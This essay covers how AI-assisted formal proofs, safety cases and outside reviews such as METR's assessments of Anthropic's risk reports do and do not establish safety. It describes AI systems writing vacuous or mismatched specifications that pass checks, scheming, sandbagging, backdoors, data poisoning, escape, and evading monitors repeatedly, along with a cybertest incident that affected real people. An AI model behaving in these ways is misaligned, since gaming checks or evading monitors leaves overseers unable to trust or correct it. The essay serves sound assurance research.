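Rocq checked that each proof establishes its formal statement, but a proof checker can't determine whether that statement is the one a reader needs. OpenNET reports that the project got its statements by automatically converting existing fuzz tests into specifications. Each theorem therefore covers only the part of a library that its test uses. The people who wrote the tests chose that part, probably without expecting anyone to prove anything about it.

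Because the conversion is automatic, the AI system can't make a proof easier by weakening an individual statement. A flaw in the conversion could affect all 239 theorems, but a reviewer would have to find it only once. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for tests that needed no changes to the code, along with previously unpublished parts of the trusted base, and has invited outsiders to check them.

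The risk is greater when an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and makes the model try again. This is true of proofs but not of the statements being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec* from a benchmark called FaithformBench. The task was to formalise the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI system declared that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became a provable theorem.

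The car in the earlier examples could have the same problem. A proof that it stops within 1 m on any road where braking is both above 8 m/s² and below 5 m/s² would be valid, because no such road exists. Two contradictory clauses are much harder to notice in a specification of several thousand lines.

An AI system can also write a formal model that doesn't match the program it is meant to describe. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store, it returned essentially the textbook version of Etcd's protocol. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. Having a second AI system review the specifications helps only partly, since in another study AI reviewers missed a quarter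 of the faulty ones.

When proofs are easy to produce, most of the remaining doubt is therefore about the statement and its assumptions, as ARIA also expects in its revised thesis. Proofs that took years had a crude safeguard. Keles points out that researchers staked their reputations on these theorems, and that other experts reviewed them and built on them. Even so, the best-known verified systems had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and the number of people able to review specifications has certainly not grown that much.

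One answer is to have people approve the statement before the AI system starts on the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google researchers did this for the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A person guides the AI agent that writes the specification. Other agents then search for proofs, which count only if they show that the code meets the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which have to be trusted. This trusted part is 1/250 the length of the proofs, but it would still fill a 520-page book at 50 lines a page, so most of Signal's users will have to rely on somebody else's reading of it.

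### Testing what a proof takes for granted

Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to publish, with every claim, a list of what they have proved, what they trust and what they have left out. Such a list would be more useful if a computer could read it. The list for one of the library theorems might contain the exact version of the code, the processor, the number of threads and the 64 MB limit. The software that assembles an application could then warn a developer who calls the library from two threads or passes it a larger file. Part of this already exists for Lean, another proof language, where a tool called comparator checks that a submitted proof establishes the agreed statement and uses only permitted axioms.

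A list of assumptions would have missed both the stack memory in Verdi and the moon at Thule, because the developers' models included neither. Finding such omissions takes experiments on the real machine.

Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit to find bugs outside the proved code. It focuses on the specification, the tools and the linking code, which together are a tiny fraction of the trusted base. The kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, but it misses the stack overflow. They designed it after finding those bugs, so the figure doesn't show how many new ones it would catch.

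The kit also tests specifications by disabling random pieces of a working program and running the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, either the disabled piece was unnecessary or the specification fails to require it, and a person has to decide which. Using this method on IronFleet, researchers in 2017 rediscovered the missing rule about repeated requests after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function. Each attempt required a slow verification run, and the researchers had to choose where the tool searched.

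When a formal model can run as a program, Tolmach and Klaus recommend testing both the model and the real software on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Matching results do not prove the two equivalent, but a single difference shows that the proof is about a different program. This would be an easy way to detect a textbook model passed off as Etcd.

Readers who can't follow the proof can also run tests like these. An operator can repeat messages and interrupt disk writes on the machines that will run the service, which the developer may never have seen.

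## How safety cases record and defend their assumptions

Proofs and tests each cover only part of what makes a car or an aircraft safe. To persuade a regulator that the whole system is safe, developers in many industries write a safety case, which combines proofs, test results and expert judgement in one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

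A safety case is always about a particular use in a particular environment, and its world model starts from that use and environment. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A good safety case for the care home would show little about whether the same robot is safe in the factory.

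### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the brakes act within half a second". Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as a test log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Safety case writers usually break a large claim into smaller ones until the evidence can support each one directly.

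Many authors draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. The current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club. GSN has six main elements. A small case for the braking car might use them like this:

| Element | What it contains | In the car's case |
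|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | G1: The car stops in time for stationary obstacles on public roads |
| Context | The setting in which to read a claim | C1: Dry public roads; 20 m/s; obstacle in view at 40 m |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | S1: Add the distance before the brakes act to the braking distance |
| Justification | A reason for accepting a claim or strategy | J1: The car covers no other distance before it stops |
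| Goals | The smaller claims | G2: The brakes act within 10 m. G3: The car then stops within 25 m |
| Assumption | A statement left unsupported on purpose | A1: Cars in service brake as well as the test car |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Sn1: Timing logs. Sn2: Brake tests on a dry track |

If someone deletes the word "dry" from C1, the top claim becomes false, because the car needs 50 m on a wet road. Everything else in the diagram stays the same, including the arithmetic and the test results. A reader could notice the error only by comparing C1 with Sn2, which shows that the brake tests took place on a dry track.

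The layout makes this easy to miss. In GSN, lines with solid arrowheads lead from a claim to whatever supports it, while lines with hollow arrowheads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A reader who follows only the solid arrows from G1 to the test logs sees "public roads" and never reaches C1. The context box may also contain only a reference, such as "Operating conditions, issue 4", with the word "dry" in another document. The developer could prevent most of this by writing "dry public roads" in G1.

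If a safety case records "dry" as context, the claim covers only dry roads, and a crash in the rain counts as a misreading of the claim. If it records "dry" as an assumption, the claim still covers every road the car will use, so the same crash counts as an error in the world model.

SCSC gives the example assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified". An argument that engineers have dealt with every hazard on their list needs this assumption, since the list contains only the hazards they thought of. SCSC says that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. GSN still improves on the older practice that *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes, in which authors often left assumptions implicit and took the context for granted.

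### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard around the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified, according to the Review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss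 Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

This hazard was already on the list, unlike the rising moon that misled the Thule warning station. The Review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to worry about a hazard still listed as open.

Thirty years of flying provided real evidence, but only about younger aircraft with a lighter workload. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the air force had flown the Nimrods harder from the late 1990s and repeatedly postponed their retirement. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. He complained that safety cases for old aircraft tend to describe them as they were designed and ignore their deterioration.

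The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft was based, knew its actual condition, but none of them helped write the safety case and very few knew it existed. Officials approved the safety case during a slide presentation.

Haddon-Cave found similar complaints in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness said that auditors checked whether a railway complied with its safety case but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted operators and maintainers to play a major part in writing them, and proposed the name "risk cases" to remind writers that their job was to manage risk rather than assume safety.

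### Arguing towards a conclusion

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objection that making such an argument invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour. She also criticises safety cases that developers write only after designing the system.

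Confirmation bias can affect the world model before anyone draws a diagram. A developer who wants to show that the car stops in time may test it on a dry track and measure a stopping distance of 35 m. Someone who wants to show that it doesn't will test it in the rain. Both can report their results honestly, but only the second will learn that the stopping distance depends on the weather.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement. Even if true, it is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous however companies document it, and governments have more reason to demand safety cases from dangerous industries.

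Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) find little empirical support for the benefits of safety cases that advocates claim. They reject some criticisms, including the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

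### Searching for defeaters

The usual reply is that a good safety case also examines why the system might be unsafe. In their Assurance 2.0 method, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2022) ask developers to search vigorously for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument could fail, while still writing it. Developers should record each defeater and its resolution for reviewers to check. The 2021 version of GSN also has symbols for such challenges.

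For the car, the record might include these entries:

| Possible defeater | Developer's response | What a reader still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rain cuts braking to 5 m/s² | Lower the speed to 17.6 m/s | Nothing more about rain |
| Rain cuts braking to 5 m/s² | Limit the claim to dry roads | Not to rely on the claim in the rain |
| Brakes wear out | Inspect them at set intervals | That somebody does the inspections |
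| A pedestrian steps out at 15 m | Accept this as a remaining risk | That the car may hit the pedestrian at about 18 m/s |

The first two rows are alternative answers to the same defeater. Either one makes the argument valid again, so a reviewer could mark the defeater as resolved. But lowering the speed protects even people who never read the safety case, while narrowing the claim helps only those who notice the new limit. Narrowing the claim is usually easier for the developer, so a reviewer should check how many defeaters the developer resolved that way.

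The record is especially useful to someone whose world model differs from the developer's. A regulator who worries about black ice can check whether the record mentions it. If it doesn't, the developer probably hasn't considered black ice, and the regulator knows what to ask about. If an ordinary safety case doesn't mention ice, the regulator can't tell whether the developer dismissed the possibility or never thought of it.

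But a developer's staff are likely to share its world model, so outsiders should join the search. Talking to the ground crew at Kinloss for an hour might have revealed more than another month of analysis by the manufacturer.

Bloomfield and Rushby's (2024) *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* also describes how to assess the confidence a case deserves, based on whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the argument survives challenge, and what risks remain. Their goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. Nobody can be sure of having reached it, since that would require knowing that the list of hazards omits nothing important.

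They calculate probabilities only for cases whose logic is already sound, which is sensible because a precise figure can distract readers from a gap in the reasoning. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of a technique typically offer an example with a plausible answer instead of testing it. The conservative formulas of Bishop and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming the worst, but someone must still supply a starting figure.

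### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have been adapting safety cases to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds of argument. An *inability* argument claims that the AI system lacks a dangerous capability, and an *alignment* argument that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Developers can also argue that their safeguards would prevent harm even if the AI system were capable of it.

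A 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues set the pattern for much of this work. Its safety case covers a particular period of deployment and aims to rule out catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built on it with a template for arguing that an AI system can't carry out or assist serious cyberattacks. Someone using the template divides the main claim into smaller claims, chooses test tasks to stand in for real attacks, and reports how the AI system performed on them. Other templates from 2024 and 2025 cover AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims, safeguards against misuse, and ways to update a safety case as new results arrive.

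The world model in a cyber template is mostly about people. It has to describe who might attack, what software they would add to the AI system, and how hard they would work to get help from it. If attackers write better prompts than the testers did, the tests will underestimate the danger, even if the testers recorded every result correctly. The tests also assume that the AI system performs as well as it can, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test and has a reason to do badly.

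Lee and colleagues explain why older methods do not transfer easily to AI. Aircraft engineers specify what each part should do, but AI developers discover many capabilities only after training. When a company builds a product on another firm's AI system, the supplier may also change that system without notice, so the safety case describes a system that is no longer in use.

The intended use is even harder to write down. McDermid and colleagues observe that work on frontier AI focuses more on capabilities than on where people will use them. Traditional engineers have a similar problem when they analyse a part separately from its use, as some car-industry standards allow. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric car motor. One car might have a motor for each front wheel and another on the rear axle, while a different car has motors only at the back. In their experience, covering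 every arrangement is harder than analysing one real design. A chatbot has far more possible uses than a motor, so the context box in its safety case will be either very long or too vague to exclude anything.

### Safe at launch, or safe by design?

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They object mainly that these cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. A developer trains an AI system, tests it, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe to release. Aviation engineers instead reduce the chance of harm through decisions made throughout an engine's development, and testing what happens when a bird hits the engine is one step among many.

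The second complaint is about hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm. The AI templates start from catastrophes, so they may leave out smaller harms with the same cause. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an AI system that has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. They ask whether this counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

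They also found that one claim in the cyber template rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This matters because GSN authors can attach assumptions to the strategy that connects a claim to its support. Leaving out the strategy removes one of the places where readers would look for those assumptions.

In the paper's example, the top goal is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. This goal is divided into two hazards, which are deception by the AI system and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence for each would come from development, deployment and the period after deployment. One possible piece of evidence is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which used a training method to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Someone at the company would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

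This is an improvement because it records choices that a test at launch can't reveal, such as what the developer removed from the training data. But the comparison with aviation is limited, because engineers can often calculate how a change to a turbine blade will affect the engine, and AI developers can't yet do the same for most changes to training. Safety cases for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished system. The example also still assumes that other hazards don't matter or that somebody has dealt with them elsewhere.

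AI companies rarely state such assumptions in their published policies. In an assessment for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company states what must be true for its protections against losing control of an AI system to work. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on it. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it acknowledged that these protections depend on assumptions, for example about what the AI system is inclined to do. It did not list the assumptions behind each protection.

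Ten developers also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in risk outside their AI systems, such as attackers becoming more skilled. An inability argument could therefore become outdated without the developer noticing, even if the AI system stayed the same.

These scores depend partly on judgement, and they apply to public policies, which are not safety cases. Some policies have also changed since the assessment, including Anthropic's in February 2026. A developer may record its assumptions in internal documents, but users and outside researchers can't check them without access to those documents.

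### Would evidence alone be better?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that developers should write safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people's beliefs less accurate, and he would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development onwards. They see his objection as a version of the old complaint about "paper safety", and think it applies more to the recent AI cases than to the method.

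Their reply describes how people should write safety cases, but Greenblatt worries about how a company with a launch date will write one. The Nimrod case shows that an established tradition and an experienced manufacturer do not guarantee a sound safety case. If a developer has already decided to release an AI system, the system's safety case deserves little weight until someone with no stake in the launch has tried to refute it.

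But the assumptions would remain even without the argument. Like the million test miles, a folder of brake tests from a dry track supports "safe on public roads" only under an unwritten assumption, which the regulator would have to work out from the test conditions.

A better remedy is to have a second team argue that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested reviewing such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence has rejected them. That history is a reason to choose another name, but it doesn't show that arguing in writing that a system is unsafe would be a waste of effort.

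Two opposing teams may both assume that the roads stay dry. If a context box in the safety case records that assumption, a cyclist or regulator who knows they get wet can dispute that specific claim. Recording the assumption does not correct the braking figure, which will stay wrong for wet roads until somebody tests the car on one.

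## What regulators and outside reviewers conclude from the same evidence

Anyone can dispute a developer's written assumptions, but settling the dispute usually takes access to the evidence behind them. AI companies decide how much of that evidence outsiders see, and even people who see the same evidence can accept a conclusion for different reasons. A well-documented example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) and the response from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems.

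### Anthropic's model of misalignment risk

The report describes Anthropic's AI systems as of 15 July 2026. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic worries that such a system could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. The argument covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal system.

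Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm, which fall into pairs.

| Target | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Holding back effort across many tasks; sabotaging particular projects |
| Future AI systems | Hiding backdoors in code; poisoning training data |
| Anthropic's control | Escaping to outside computers; running unnoticed on Anthropic's own |
| Other organisations | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

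It then divides the total risk into three parts:

*total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + risk from deliberate engineering*

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises by accident in training and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from the same kind of misalignment causing harm in some other way. The last part is the risk that a person or an AI system builds in misalignment on purpose.

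Within covered risk, Anthropic separates misalignment it has already observed from severe misalignment it may have missed. The unknown kind can be pervasive, which means it affects behaviour across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means only particular inputs bring it out. For each kind, the risk is a product:

*chance that it exists × expected harm if nothing stops it × chance that safeguards fail*

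Anthropic rates these factors in words and defends each rating with a numbered claim.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

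A product is small if any one of its factors is small enough, so the argument appears to have several layers of protection. The formula also makes the argument's weakest part easy to find. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies mainly on the low chance that it exists, and has much less confidence in its safeguards.

Risks outside the eight pathways Anthropic identified get less analysis. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and Anthropic supports it mostly by explaining how carefully it looked for pathways. Safety-case authors record the same assumption as "all credible hazards have been identified". More evidence about the eight pathways can't establish it, because Anthropic could still have missed a ninth.

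### The claim about covert capabilities

In Claim 1, Anthropic says that its AI systems are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to assess and restrain them. This claim does not appear in the formula, but much of the argument depends on it. If it is true, Anthropic would probably have noticed any serious misalignment, and the fact that it hasn't is good evidence that there is none.

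How much a clean test result should reassure a reader depends on how likely the tests are to expose a problem. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that an AI system has a severe hidden misalignment, and the tests would expose one 90% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the suspicion should fall to about 1.1%. But if the misalignment is hidden well enough that the tests would expose it only 20% of the time, the same result should lower the suspicion only to about 8.2%.

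Claim 3 relies on such results twice, since Anthropic found no severe pervasive misalignment either in earlier systems with similar training or in its assessment of the current ones. Anthropic also cites experiments in which it deliberately trained AI systems to be misaligned and their behaviour was easy to spot. Those experiments depend less on Claim 1, but catching obvious misalignment is little evidence that subtle misalignment would be caught. Claim 4 uses weaker versions of the same arguments, and Claim 2 depends partly on finding no sign of covert misbehaviour.

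One further argument for Claim 4 is that a system would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and current systems are not capable enough. This argument relies on capability tests that the AI system has not failed on purpose, but it doesn't rely directly on Claim 1.

For most harm from internal use, Claim 5 depends on four steps. A misaligned system would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would respond in time. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, its chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But a system that has a way to evade the monitor can use it all ten times, so the chance of detection could stay near zero however often the system tried.

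So if Claim 1 is false, several factors rise together. Suppose that when it is true, pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards have a 10% chance of failing against it, and that when it is false, these figures are 10% and 90%. The chance of both is 0.1% in the first case and 9% in the second. A reader who is 95% sure of Claim 1 should put it at

*0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 9% ≈ 0.55%*

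This is more than five times the figure for a reader with no doubts. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying would give only about 0.2%, because this method treats the two failures as unrelated.

The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its AI systems might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Another is that they may recognise tests more often than it believes.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs in one of those tests affected real people and organisations. Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported a rating of "very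 low". In effect, it allowed for the chance that those arguments were wrong, much as Ord and colleagues recommend. Outsiders can't tell how large the allowance is, because it is a change from one phrase to another.

### Agreement for a different reason

METR published its review of the misalignment argument in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not alter any conclusion.

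The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the AI systems' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker to the reviewers than the public evidence did. Someone who read only the public version would therefore probably overestimate the safeguards.

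Anthropic and METR appear to agree, but their reasons imply different things about the next AI system. Suppose a developer and a reviewer both calculate the risk of a catastrophe as the chance that a system would try to cause one times the chance that an attempt would succeed. The developer puts the chance of an attempt at 0.1%, and the reviewer puts it at 10%. They agree that the chance of success is 0.1% for today's system and 20% for a more capable successor.

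| Reader | Chance that it tries | Risk today | Risk with the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reviewer | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |

If "low" means below one in 1,000, the developer and the reviewer both rate today's system low-risk. The reviewer would withdraw that rating once the chance of success passed 1%, but the developer would keep it, because even certain success would only bring the risk up to the limit. A regulator who records only that both said "low" loses this difference, which matters most for the next decision.

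A developer who assumes a dry road and a regulator who assumes a wet one can both conclude that a car travelling at 17 m/s will stop within 40 m. At a higher speed they may disagree, because the car could stop within 40 m on a dry road but not on a wet one.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR already based its agreement about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 partly on what those systems could not do. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in March, with access to an unredacted version, and disagreed mainly about how much Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect. Over about a year, the AI systems became much more capable while the dispute over detection remained unresolved.

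Limits on capability are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. This judgement concerns research, not sabotage, but the same shortage of hard tasks would affect any argument that an AI system is too weak to be dangerous.

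### Reviews of the automated-research argument

Anthropic's reports also cover AI systems that automate research and development, including the development of better AI. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low, based partly on a survey of how people used its AI systems. METR reviewed this argument in May in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, using additional non-public material supplied by Anthropic and non-public information from an earlier review.

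METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It had a small sample and coarse answer options, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Better survey answers would not have fixed that omission, because it was in the world model.

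METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the February report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A regulator who had only the report would have had good reason to reject a conclusion that was probably true.

By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. The company now rated the risk as "low", with less conviction than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July systems was low, but METR thought it plausible that those systems had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy measures R&D acceleration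 against a doubling of the rate of progress before AI assistance. Nobody can observe how fast the same staff would have progressed without AI, so two careful readers can disagree about whether the same systems have crossed such a threshold.

METR had far more access this time. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

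In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it into an overall judgment. Even readers who fully trust METR's honesty therefore can't check whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

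Outside reviewers' access continues to grow. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, along with office space and company computers (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. People who work inside a company can find assumptions that its documents omit, as the ground crew at Kinloss could have for the Nimrod. But they may also gradually adopt the company's view of what is normal.

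All of this depends on Anthropic's consent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz criticised that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What the law fixes and what it leaves to the developer

A law can prescribe part of the world model, such as the hazards a developer must consider, and leave the rest to the developer. The European Union's AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 differ in which parts they prescribe.

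For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act starts from the *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider chooses this purpose, but the definition covers advertising and sales statements as well as instructions and technical documents. So a company can't limit the intended purpose to producing shortlists that a person will check and then sell the software as a way to stop reading applications.

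The Act also requires providers to assess *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If busy recruiters are likely to accept every ranking without reading it, the provider's world model has to include that behaviour, even though the instructions forbid it. The provider therefore can't exclude such misuse from the assessment by narrowing the stated purpose.

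For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance before sale. Afterwards, market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can also get the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. An authority that doubts an assumption can test it, but usually only once the system is in use.

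The Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose AI, which has no single intended purpose. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Every signatory must analyse four risks and look for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories write scenarios of how the harm might occur, and they decide how many to write and in how much detail.

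They report the results to the EU's AI Office with a justification for accepting the remaining risk. The report must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is close to requiring a list of assumptions. If the justification were METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic, the report would include a sentence such as "this conclusion lapses if the AI system becomes capable of evading our monitors". The Code also requires independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. Under the Act itself, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code, when documents are not enough.

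SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One kind of incident is an AI system evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds, assess these risks and use outside assessors. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use.

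Under California's SB 53, the developer chooses the thresholds and methods. It can redact trade secrets and security information from what it publishes, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can. California can fine a developer for not following its own framework or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law gives no agency the power to run its own tests on the AI system.

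| Rule | What the rule fixes | What the developer chooses | Can the regulator test assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Foreseeable misuse counts | Intended purpose; first judgement of what is foreseeable | Yes, mostly after sale |
| EU Code of Practice | Four risks; conditions that would end the justification | Scenarios and their detail | Yes, through the AI Office's powers under the Act |
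| California's SB 53 | Definition of catastrophe; topics to disclose | Thresholds, methods and safeguards | No, it reads what the developer discloses |

The power to test is of little use without staff who know what to test, and disclosure can still help if outsiders read the documents closely. But requiring disclosure gives developers a reason to promise little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Both can be right, since a company that faces fines for breaking its own promises has good reason to keep the enforceable ones flexible.

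### What a guarantee needs in order to travel

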